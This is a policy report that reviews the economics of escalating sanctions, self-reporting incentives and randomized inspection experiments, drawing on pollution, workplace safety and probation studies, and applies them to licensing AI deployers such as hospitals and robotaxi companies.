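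Braithwaite found some support for the claim in a classification of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One cluster, which he calls the "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. It included the central bank, which could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal, which could close a station. He says he could not measure the agencies' effectiveness from the data, and he presents the theory as tentative. An agency that never uses its powers may have persuaded everyone to comply or may have given up on enforcement, and only evidence on what the operators did could distinguish the two.

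Baldwin and Black collect objections to the pyramid, and several apply to AI. Starting at the bottom works poorly for potentially catastrophic risks, where the regulator may need to go straight to the top. Some regulators meet a company too rarely for tit-for-tat to work. A hospital that uses AI might answer to a health regulator, a privacy regulator and an AI regulator, and it will not learn much from their responses if one is forgiving while another is strict. The pyramid can also be unfair, because a cooperative company that caused widespread harm could get milder treatment than a stubborn one that committed a minor breach. Braithwaite later suggested negotiating with virtuous companies, deterring calculating ones, and taking the license away from incompetent or irrational ones. That would handle some of these cases, but the regulator would have to know which kind of company it was facing.

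When a regulator starts with persuasion, an operator also faces very little penalty for a first violation and can put off a repair until the regulator loses patience. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to escalate after the first violation, after a second, or after the operator fails to fix the first.

### Fining the violation or the failure to repair it

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer compare these triggers in an appendix to *Escalation of Scrutiny*, their study of American air pollution enforcement (its empirical estimates appear below with the other enforcement records). In the first period of their two-period example, an inspector finds one violation at a plant, and the plant decides whether to pay for a repair that might not work. A new violation may arise in the second period whatever the plant does, so the second inspection finds zero, one or two outstanding violations.

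The model is algebraic, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose the repair costs 40 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and a new violation arises with probability 0.25. If the operator attempts the repair, it can expect 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 violations at the second inspection. If it does nothing, the old violation remains and the expected number is 1.25. The probability of two violations at once is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 with the repair attempt and 0.25 without it.

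The simplest rule is a fine of 50 for each outstanding violation at each inspection. The operator pays 50 at the first inspection whether or not it decides to repair. At the second, it expects to pay 22.5 if it has repaired and 62.5 if it hasn't. Repairing therefore saves it 40 in fines, which is what the repair costs, so 50 is the lowest fine that gets the operator to repair, assuming it does so when the two choices cost the same. A slightly higher fine would make that assumption unnecessary. An operator that repairs still expects to pay 72.5 in fines, including 50 for a violation it had no chance to fix before the first inspection.

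A regulator could instead fine the operator 200 for having two outstanding violations and nothing for having one. The operator then expects to pay 0.05 × 200 = 10 if it repairs and 0.25 × 200 = 50 if it doesn't. Repairing again lowers the expected fine by 40, so the operator repairs. Blundell and colleagues call this static escalation, because the fine depends only on how many violations are outstanding at the time.

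Under dynamic escalation, the regulator also considers the operator's history. It charges a penalty of 40 if the operator had a violation and did not try to repair it. An operator that pays for the repair owes no penalty, even if the repair fails and a new violation occurs.

| Rule | Expected fines if the operator repairs | Expected fines if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for each outstanding violation | 72.5 | 112.5 |
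| 200 for two outstanding violations | 10 | 50 |
| 40 for failing to repair | 0 | 40 |

All three rules produce the same repair, but they differ in how much they punish operators that did what the regulator wanted. The 200 fine would hit about five of every 100 operators that paid for the repair, because their repairs failed and they then had a new violation. Blundell and colleagues assume that imposing fines is costly for the regulator, so the regulator prefers rules that rarely require them. The savings also make it worthwhile to demand more expensive repairs. The argument is stronger for licenses than for fines, because a suspension harms patients or passengers as well as the operator. A regulator that suspended hospitals for having two open violations would sometimes close one that had tried to fix its system. It could avoid this by suspending only hospitals that hadn't tried.

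The result depends on generous assumptions, above all that inspections take place every period, cost nothing and reveal every violation. It also assumes that the regulator can see whether the operator paid for a repair. If the regulator caught only half of the failures to repair, the fine would have to rise from 40 to 80, and if it caught only 10 percent, the fine would have to be 400. False findings bring back the earlier problem. If inspectors wrongly accused 10 percent of the operators that did repair, the fine would have to be at least 44.4, and those operators would pay an average of 4.4 each. An AI deployer could also retrain a model in a way that improves its score on the regulator's test without removing the fault, and a rule that rewards effort would reward that too.

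In the model, the operator also cannot prevent the first violation. If it could, the rules would give it different incentives to do so. Avoiding the first violation would save the operator 100 in fines and repairs under the fine per violation, 50 under the fine for two violations, and only 40, the price of the repair, under the fine for failing to repair. Charging nothing for a first violation is therefore reasonable when violations are mostly bad luck or do little damage before someone fixes them, but it is a bad rule for a robotaxi fault that could kill someone on the first day.

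Finally, the regulator in the model can commit to its penalties in advance. By the second period, a fine can no longer bring about the repair, and fining is costly, so a regulator free to change its mind would let the operator off. An operator that foresaw this would not repair. Fixed penalty schedules and published escalation policies help by making leniency harder, but they also make it harder to excuse an operator with a good reason for the delay. Regulators also rarely know what a repair costs, and a deployer whose repair would cost 60 would rather pay a fine of 40 and keep the fault. Blundell and colleagues conclude that, for simple distributions of repair costs, the regulator still gets more operators to repair under dynamic escalation than under the other rules.

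### When an operator will report itself

A regulator that can't inspect everything depends on what operators tell it. Blundell and colleagues treat polluting plants' own reports as accurate, following earlier researchers who reasoned that a plant risks far more by deceiving regulators than by exceeding its emission limits. It is not obvious that the same is true of AI deployers.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to Becker's model. An operator that has committed a violation can report it and pay a certain sanction *r*. If it stays silent, the regulator examines it with probability *p* and, if it does, imposes a sanction *s*. The expected cost of silence is *p* × *s*, so the operator reports if *r* is no greater than that. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with a fine of $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of detection.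 Silence costs $100 on average, so a violator will report if the fine for doing so is $99.

A 90 percent discount for confessing barely changes a violator's reasons for violating if it faced an expected fine of $100 and now pays $99. An operator deciding whether to violate considers whichever is cheaper, reporting or staying silent. If the regulator sets the fine for self-reporting, *r*, equal to the probability of detection, *p*, times the full fine, *s*, the two options cost the same and deterrence is unchanged. The discount required is *s* × (1 − *p*), so it should be largest where the regulator is least likely to discover the violation by itself. Kaplow and Shavell note that, in practice, reductions for those who admit violations are often modest even when detection is unlikely.

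Self-reporting means the regulator no longer has to examine the operators that report. If 100 of 1,000 operators are violators and all of them report, a regulator with a 10 percent examination rate would carry out 90 examinations instead of 100, a fairly small saving. Early warning is probably worth more to an AI regulator. Polinsky and Shavell mention that prompt reporting makes a toxic leak easier to contain. Similarly, a hospital that reports a faulty model lets the regulator warn every other hospital using it.

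Operators might also report a small failure to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to many kinds of violation and find that the regulator should punish lying as heavily as it can and examine operators most often when they report nothing. Suppose the maximum sanction is 100, and the sanctions after a report are 10 for a serious failure and 4 for a minor one. Under their formula, the regulator examines 10 percent of the operators that report nothing, 6.25 percent of those that report a minor failure, and none that report a serious one. An operator that describes a serious failure as minor receives a sanction of 4 and has a 6.25 percent chance of receiving another 96, for an expected total of 10, the same as if it had told the truth. An AI regulator that focused its audits on companies with many incident reports would be doing the reverse of what Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

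The model assumes that operators know about their own failures. A hospital may never notice that its AI system misses a certain kind of tumor, and no discount will make it report something it doesn't know. Worse, it may choose not to monitor the system if what it finds would make it liable. Polinsky and Shavell cite Arlen's 1994 point that companies may avoid monitoring their employees for the same reason. The monitoring conditions that Smith suggested would help, because missing records would be a violation whether or not the hospital knew of a fault.

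### Reporting under the threat of suspension

With a license, the sanction after a report is often uncertain as well. For example, a robotaxi company that would lose $50 million if suspended might have a serious failure that nobody outside the company knows about. If it conceals the failure, there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will find out and suspend it. If it reports the failure, there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator will decide the system is too dangerous to keep running. The expected cost is $5 million for concealing and $15 million for reporting, so a company that minimizes its expected cost will stay silent.

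A harsher suspension would make this worse. If suspension cost $100 million, staying silent would cost the company $10 million and reporting would cost it $30 million, so the advantage of staying silent would double from $10 million to $20 million. As long as suspension is the only penalty whether or not the company reports, it reports only if suspension is no more likely after a report than after a failure it tried to hide, however much suspension costs.

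One remedy is to raise the chance of detecting concealment to 30 percent, so that hiding a failure costs the company $15 million, the same as reporting it. Regulators could do this by requiring tamper-proof logs, protecting whistleblowers or collecting crash reports from the police. The company acts on its own estimate of the risk, so catching concealment often deters less if the regulator never publicizes it. The chance of detection also varies greatly with the type of failure. A robotaxi crash on a city street has witnesses and probably cameras, although Cruise still left important details out of its account of a 2023 crash, as a later section describes. A cancer missed by a model is harder to identify as an AI failure because it looks much like one missed by a doctor.

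The regulator could instead lower the chance of suspension after a report to 10 percent or less, which would cut the expected cost of reporting to $5 million or less. This costs the regulator little, but failures become no more costly to the company than they were when it kept quiet. With detection at 30 percent, a failure has an expected cost of $15 million whether or not the company reports it, so the company has three times as much reason to prevent one. Publicity and lawsuits can also discourage reporting. If reporting brought $3 million in lost business, the chance of suspension would have to fall to 4 percent before the company would report.

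The remaining remedy is a separate penalty for concealment. With a 10 percent chance of detection, an extra $100 million penalty raises the loss on discovery to $150 million and the expected loss to $15 million. The rule punishes the decision to hide the failure, which the company controls, more than the failure itself, which it may not control. But a company cannot lose more than its assets, so one with only $60 million to lose faces an expected loss of at most $6 million from hiding the failure, however large the penalty. The penalty also has to grow very quickly as detection becomes less likely. If a hospital with the same $50 million at stake had only a 1 percent chance of being caught hiding its model's missed cancers, the extra penalty would have to be $1.45 billion to produce the same $15 million expected loss.

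Combining the remedies is more realistic. With a 20 percent chance of detection, an extra penalty of $25 million would be enough, since 20 percent of $75 million is also $15 million. The discount for reporting can also depend on timing. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the less evidence the police have when someone confesses, the larger the reduction should be. A company that reports on the day of a crash would then get a much larger discount than one that reports after investigators have asked for the video.

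Lowering the chance of suspension is dangerous if the system is unsafe. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning about incapacitation, a regulator that suspends a license to prevent harm should keep the operator out for as long as the expected harm exceeds the cost of doing so, regardless of how it learned of the danger. But to encourage reporting, the regulator's response must depend heavily on how it found out. A shorter suspension can satisfy both requirements. If the regulator suspended 30 percent of the companies that reported but let each return as soon as it proved a repair, at an average cost of $15 million instead of $50 million, a company's expected cost would be $4.5 million if it reported and still $5 million if it stayed silent. Companies would therefore still report, and the dangerous systems would be out of operation until they were repaired.

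Escalating penalties for repeat violations can undo this arrangement. Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons for punishing repeat offenders more when ordinary penalties deter too little. The prospect of a heavier penalty next time adds to the cost of violating now, and a record helps to identify the operators most likely to offend again. But a failure that a company reports always goes on its record, while a concealed failure does so only if the regulator finds out. Suppose a recorded failure adds $2 million to the company's expected future penalties. Reporting now costs $6.5 million, even with the shorter suspension, while silence costs 10 percent of $52 million, or $5.2 million, so the company goes back to hiding the failure. The regulator could leave reported failures out of the count that determines the next penalty and still use them to decide which systems to inspect, but a company that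 expects more inspections after every report will take those into account too.

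## Experiments on inspection, certainty and severity

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of detection, *p*, should deter as much as doubling the sanction, *s*. Experiments can test this without the bias of enforcement records, which overrepresent operators that might have improved anyway. Injury rates, for example, usually fall after a bad spell whether or not an inspector comes. If an agency chooses which workplaces to inspect at random, the inspected and uninspected groups differ at the start only by luck.

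### Who gets inspected

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Each control came from the same industry and region as its inspected workplace, and when several were available, the researchers used the one closest in size. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often order companies to keep fuller injury logs, which makes injuries seem to rise. An AI regulator would have the same problem with error logs kept by hospitals themselves.

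In testimony to a House subcommittee, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs than the controls. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 percent of the controls, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also did not detect any loss of jobs, pay or sales, although the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 percent.

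These were small, single-site firms with an average of 34 employees. An inspection might have helped by forcing a repair, giving the owner useful advice or reminding everyone about safety, and the comparison can't separate these effects. It also leaves out general deterrence. If the uninspected firms were taking more care because they feared a visit, the inspection program prevented more injuries than the comparison shows.

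Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a random set of industrial plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The sample had 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, because the random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

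The regulator was already targeting its inspections aggressively. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra inspections had little effect.

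Becker's formula offers a further explanation, because doubling *p* has little effect when *s* is close to zero. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. If a plant slightly above the limit expects each citation to cost it $100, going from one inspection a year to two adds $100 to its expected penalty, which is too little to justify buying a filter.

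The California result is compatible with this. Cal/OSHA's lottery covered only dangerous industries, so even its random visits were likely to find something worth fixing. A new AI regulator would know much less about its licensees than either agency did. It could inspect deployers at random for the first year or two, mainly to learn which kinds fail, and then concentrate on those. Some random visits would still be useful later, since Duflo and colleagues found that even Gujarat's experienced regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

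### Paying and checking auditors

Gujarat also required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. The formal penalties were severe, since an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification and the regulator could close a plant that broke the rules. But plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the pollution readings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent technicians to repeat the readings at some plants under the usual system and found that 29 percent of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

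The researchers then tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Technicians made unannounced visits to recheck a random sample of readings, and auditors knew that the chance of a recheck was 20 percent. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

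False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Those plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

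The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, although the researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The legal penalties for plants and auditors were the same in both groups. The threat of losing their certification had not kept auditors honest when few people checked their work and the client could hire someone else.

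The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem. It would bar verifiers' pay from depending on their findings, but a verifier that expects to lose the client over a harsh report would still have a reason to write a mild one. Assigning verifiers at random and rechecking their work would address this more directly. Rechecking an AI model may be harder than sampling a chimney, because the technicians would need the same version of the model and similar cases to test it on.

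### Publicity

In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local media and trade publications a press release about any case with a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. The cutoff created a natural experiment. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved about as badly as one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces improve more after fines just above $40,000 than after fines just below it, publicity is the likely reason, because the fines are almost the same.

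*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff and found that publicizing one facility's violations led other facilities to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. This is general deterrence, which the California comparison could not measure. The result applies most directly to violations with fines near $40,000, and it might not hold if an agency publicized every minor breach and people stopped reading the releases.

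Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association notes in a summary that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. It might be even weaker for a robotaxi company, which has no drivers to organize, unless passengers or city officials reacted instead. Johnson studied violations that OSHA had uncovered, so his results don't show whether companies that expect publicity become less willing to report their own failures.

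### Swift and certain sanctions

Experiments on probation come closest to testing a complete sequence of sanctions. Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison under certain conditions, and a court can tighten those conditions or revoke probation. Under ordinary probation, officers often tolerated many violations before one led to revocation and a long prison term. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm of Hawaii began a program called HOPE that instead imposed a small penalty for every violation.

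HOPE starts with a warning hearing, where the judge explains the rules. Probationers then take frequent random drug tests. Anyone who fails one is arrested on the spot, has a hearing within days and usually spends a few days in jail, with longer stays for further violations. Alm told probationers that those who came in after a violation would serve less time than those the police had to find. This is close to the discount for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

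Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, ran a randomized trial in Honolulu with 493 probationers whom probation officers considered likely to fail. They assigned 330 to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, and kept everyone assigned to HOPE in that group's results, including those who skipped the warning hearing. Over the next year, HOPE probationers failed 13 percent of their drug tests on average, compared with 46 percent for the control group. They were less than half as likely to be arrested again, and courts sentenced them to about half as many days behind bars.

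Hawken and Kleiman also have some evidence on severity. Judges at first gave jail terms of different lengths for similar violations, but became more consistent after learning that longer terms were not followed by fewer violations. The judges did not assign terms at random, however, and may have given longer ones to people who were harder to deter.

By 2015, 28 states had programs like HOPE. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the model on 1,504 people in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews policy trials, gives the follow-up period as 21 months, compared with 12 in Hawaii.

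| | Hawaii | Four mainland counties |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 493 | 1,504 |
| Average prior arrests | about 17 | 7 |
| Arrested again, HOPE | 21% | 40% |
| Arrested again, ordinary probation | 47% | 44% |
| Probation revoked, HOPE | 7% | 25% |
| Probation revoked, ordinary probation | 15% | 22% |

The four-point difference in arrests on the mainland could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from about nine points fewer arrests to one point more, which rules out an effect as large as Hawaii's 26 points. HOPE probationers also spent more time in jail, an average of 47 days compared with 33 in the comparison group, and each cost more over two years, about $14,700 compared with $11,400. Many small sanctions can add up to more than a few large ones, so an AI regulator that suspended a service for three days after every lapse could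 impose more total suspension time than one that used fewer, longer suspensions.

HOPE improved the behavior it monitored most closely. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 30 percent of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44 percent of the comparison group, and that fewer failed to pay their fees. HOPE probationers were more likely to have a recorded violation (89 percent versus 82 percent), but they also took more than five times as many drug tests, so this difference is weak evidence about how they behaved.

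In *Still HOPEful*, Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) argue that the trial was more successful than most people believe. The researchers had named drug use as an outcome before the trial began, but their main article left it out, even though it improved significantly. The criticism is fair, although CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's program-rating service, reports that the twelve-month drug results came from only 149 people.

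Even on this more favorable reading, HOPE changed compliance with probation conditions more than crime. A hospital that loses its AI license for a few days whenever its logs are incomplete will probably keep better logs, but its patients will be safer only if somebody uses the logs to find and fix errors.

### Why Hawaii's results may not have carried over

Differences in ordinary probation may explain why HOPE's results varied between sites. In Oregon, jail was the next recorded event after 481 of the control group's 1,115 violations, so many of those probationers were already receiving fairly certain punishment. In Arkansas the figure was 49 of 432. CrimeSolutions reports significantly fewer arrests under HOPE in Arkansas and Texas, where ordinary probation seldom led straight to jail, which fits this explanation. But HOPE probationers in Arkansas were also more likely to have a new conviction,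 and in Massachusetts arrests did not fall significantly even though HOPE and ordinary probation differed in a similar way.

The final sanction was also weaker in at least two of the mainland counties, where revocation could lead to only about 90 days in prison. Alm had warned probationers that he might send them to prison for 5, 10 or 20 years if they kept violating the rules. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the shorter sentences gave people less reason to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this, since in their pyramid mild sanctions work because a severe one can follow. The trial did not vary the length of the final sentence, so this explanation remains a guess.

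The people in the trials also differed. Those in Hawaii were about five years older on average and had more than twice as many prior arrests. Lattimore and colleagues formed the impression from interviews that HOPE helped people at the beginning of a criminal career and those worn out by a long one, but not the people in between, who were used to jail and not yet tired of it. The Hawaii group may have included more people who were ready to stop offending.

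Poor implementation is a less convincing explanation. Each county met a 60 percent standard on at least nine of eleven program elements. The counties struggled most with speed. They often failed to hold a hearing within three days of a violation, though about three-quarters of violators had one within a week. Humphreys and Kilmer, however, think some outcomes depended on how well a county carried out the program. Alm has since said that HOPE was meant to have a strong rehabilitation program, supported by sanctions. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the government's call for applicants did not describe such a program.

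The original result may also have been partly luck. Straight Talk on Evidence cites a review of 43 large cancer-drug trials, 72 percent of which failed to reproduce the promising results of smaller ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as Hawaii's, but programs attract replications because their first results are striking, and striking results tend to be overestimates. After 76 months, 42 percent of Hawaii's HOPE group had faced a new charge, against 47 percent of the controls, and the difference was not significant. About 35 percent of the controls had moved into HOPE by then, so the later comparison probably understates the effect. Revocations were still much lower in the HOPE group, at 13 percent versus 27 percent.

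Other studies found little or no effect. In *Decide Your Time*, O'Connell, Brent and Visher randomly assigned 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware to a similar program or ordinary probation and found no discernible difference in drug use or reoffending. In *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations and found a statistically significant but very small reduction in reoffending (effect size −0.058).

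Washington State had better results, but the study did not use random assignment, and marijuana became legal there during the study. Kleiman (2016), in *Swift–Certain–Fair*, writes that the state's program improved substantially on earlier practice after officials changed the sanctions to discourage absconding, which is the probationer's equivalent of concealment.

### Suspending licenses at random

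None of these researchers randomly assigned the suspension of an operating license. Cal/OSHA randomized visits, and the Gujarat experiments changed the number of inspections and the way auditors worked. Johnson used a cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine's size. HOPE made punishment faster, more certain and usually milder together, so even a clear success would not have shown which change was responsible. Pattavina and colleagues' review is the most recent of these studies, but it too is about probation and adds no evidence on suspending licenses.

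HOPE's success in Hawaii and its disappointing results on the mainland are both weak evidence about whether swift sanctions would work on companies. A few days in jail does resemble a short suspension, since both take away a conditional freedom and then return it. But Hawken and Kleiman expected HOPE to work because crime attracts impulsive people, who respond more to immediate threats than to distant ones. A hospital, with its lawyers and annual budget, might take a small chance of suspension next year quite seriously.

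A trial could randomly assign a suspension or a restriction to operators whose violations already justified either one. It would have to exclude cases too dangerous for a restriction. This design would be more defensible than suspending licenses by lottery. A regulator needs grounds for each suspension, so a lottery would be hard to defend in court, and it could also close a safe service while leaving a dangerous one open.

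Such a trial would also need about 900 violators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in repeat violations from 20 percent to 15 percent. A national regulator of clinics might eventually find that many, but a regulator of robotaxi companies never would.

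## Licensed facilities: what enforcement records show

Regulators have escalated sanctions against factories, reactors and nursing homes for decades. They did not assign the sanctions at random, so researchers have to infer what the operators would have done otherwise. Blundell and colleagues, whose two-period model of escalating fines appears earlier in this report, estimate that damage from air pollution would rise by 164 percent if the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped treating repeat violators of the Clean Air Act more harshly and total fines stayed the same. They also estimate that holding pollution at its current level without escalation would require 519 percent more in fines.

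### Repeat violators of the Clean Air Act

The EPA and its state partners classify industrial plants as compliant, regular violators, or "high priority violators", whose violations are especially serious or repeated. A high priority violator faces more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for repair, and keeps that status until it resolves every outstanding violation, including minor ones. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. In 2012 it was fined double the usual amount for another small release, of a kind that had happened there before. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and returned to ordinary oversight in 2013.

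The data cover 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. About 88 percent of the plants never left compliance, and only 4 percent became high priority violators.

| In an average quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
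| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of investing in a repair | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

These averages can't show whether escalation works. High priority violators may repair more often because they have more to repair, and inspectors who visit more often will find more violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to pay for a repair. The repair might fail, but it improves the plant's chances of returning to compliance and avoiding later penalties. The researchers can't observe repair costs, so they infer them from how large a saving in penalties it takes for plants to repair. They can estimate this because penalties rise more steeply in some regions and industries than in others.

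On average, a repair costs a plant as much as a $480,000 fine would, and each quarter in high priority status costs as much as a $10,900 fine, on top of the actual fines. Some of the cost of high priority status may be damage to the plant's reputation. Reporters obtained and published an EPA watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and the publicity seems to have brought those plants unwelcome attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

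At these averages, a high priority violator loses about $19,000 a quarter from fines and the status itself, so its losses would equal the cost of the repair after a little over six years. A regular violator paying $610 a quarter in fines would take almost 200 years to pay that much. It probably has more reason to fear becoming a high priority violator than its current fines.

### What the 164 percent depends on

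To simulate enforcement without escalation, the researchers charged regular and high priority violators the same fine if their plants were similar in location, industry and potential for harm. They also removed the extra cost of high priority status. The detailed results come from a 2019 draft, whose headline estimates of 167 and 533 percent are close to the published ones. In the simulation, the share of plants in high priority status rises from 1.3 to 30 percent, and inspections more than double. The share of plants investing each quarter falls only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.47 percent, so the damage seems to come mainly from changes in which plants invest and when. Plants with expensive repairs can put them off for years if the fine never rises.

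This explanation requires plants to differ in ways the regulator can't use to set individual fines. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The version with different costs fits the data better, because some plants invest repeatedly while others in the same position rarely do. But its estimate of the increase is also imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from roughly 30 percent to almost 300 percent.

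The comparison also makes the system without escalation look weak, because total fines stay constant while the number of violators grows. The average fine per violator falls from about $6,300 to $900 a quarter, and few regulators would choose a system that punished each violator less as violations became more common. The other simulation avoids this problem by letting fines rise until pollution returns to its original level, which takes about $1,900 per plant per quarter instead of $300. But both simulations remove the burden of high priority status, which in the simpler version of the model is equivalent to about half of all the fines, so some of the extra fines would only replace that burden.

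Making the escalation steeper helps much less than having escalation at all. Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3 percent. When the researchers instead set fines equal to the harm each violator caused, pollution damage fell by 13 percent and the share of regular violators fell by more than half, but total fines were about 180 times higher. High priority violators currently face fines about 13 times higher than regular violators do, although their pollution does only about twice as much damage. The EPA's system is therefore lenient toward first violations.

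The model provides little evidence about preventing first violations, because plants in compliance make no decisions in it. It treats a plant that maintains its equipment well for fear of the EPA as one that avoided a violation by chance. The simulations also keep the EPA's inspection policy fixed and assume that plants correctly predict how the agency will treat them. Small changes in how a plant operates do not count as investments, so if escalation also encourages those changes, the study underestimates the value of escalation.

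Some of the measurements are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Blundell and colleagues treat plants whose status is unknown as compliant, although the status is usually unknown because nobody inspected them on time. They could match emissions data to only 59 percent of the relevant observations and filled in missing values with estimates. They inferred most repairs from EPA codes showing that a violation had been resolved. For 45 percent of the inferred repairs at plants that also appeared in a Texas dataset, the Texas records showed a new pollution-control device within four quarters.

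The study also does not test suspension or revocation. Its plants pay fines and make repairs, but sanctions never drive them out of business. Closing plants over small infractions would weaken political support for the EPA and the law, so the agency has a reason to avoid it. The results are therefore evidence for the middle of a licensing regulator's sequence of sanctions, where the regulator escalates through inspections, fines and public lists of violators until the operator makes a repair.

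### Reviews of escalation in other industries

Escalation has a mixed record elsewhere. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, searched more than 1,000 articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 30 that directly assessed how well their approach performed. The articles describe 24 separate cases, 19 of which used some form of tit-for-tat, often with an enforcement pyramid. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, either the result depended heavily on how regulators applied the approach or there was no clear difference.

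These counts weight large and small studies equally, and half of the favorable cases include no figure for the improvement. Many of the studies also covered less than five years, which may be too short for operators to learn how a new regulator behaves. Van der Heijden finds strong evidence of success only for taxation. Tax offices deal with the same people every year and can measure the result in money, two advantages that an AI regulator might lack.

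In one of the eight successes, local officials in China's Jiangsu Province reversed the usual order. They enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first, and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. The initial strictness showed firms what the rules required and that officials would enforce them. Firms would not know how seriously to take a new AI regulator either, so it could begin by firmly enforcing a few clear duties, such as keeping logs, and use persuasion for the harder questions.

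Escalation can also provoke resistance. Van der Heijden cites a study of the Dutch food safety authority by Mascini and van Wijk, which found that businesses tended to see inspectors as harsher than the inspectors intended. Tough enforcement against already skeptical businesses risked making them more skeptical, in a "vicious circle of antagonism". Another study he cites found that formal enforcement can backfire after a certain point. But where the rule of law is weak, companies may think they can manipulate a friendly regulator.

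In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) draws on ethnographic studies of compliance to argue that tit-for-tat works best when people think the law is morally right, because they then see a penalty as deserved. If they think a rule is pointless, a heavier penalty gives them another reason to resent it. Gezelius does not test this hypothesis statistically. If he is right, a hospital that lost part of its license because its model had missed cancers would probably respond better than one that lost the same part over the format of a report.

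*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) points out that gradual escalation is also difficult to carry out. Inspectors differ in how they read an operator's attitude, so two operators with the same violation can get different treatment. Regulators may escalate the easy cases and avoid the difficult ones, where they are more likely to make a mistake. After an accident, politicians may push a lenient agency to become strict suddenly, which can destroy the trust it had built. These problems make the six failures hard to interpret, because an agency that has formally adopted a pyramid may not be using it.

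Statistical evidence on corporate crime points toward combining sanctions. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policies and mixtures of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its results varied with the type of study. Mixtures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The paper recommends consistent inspections with some cooperation or education, and likens the successful mixtures to Braithwaite's pyramid.

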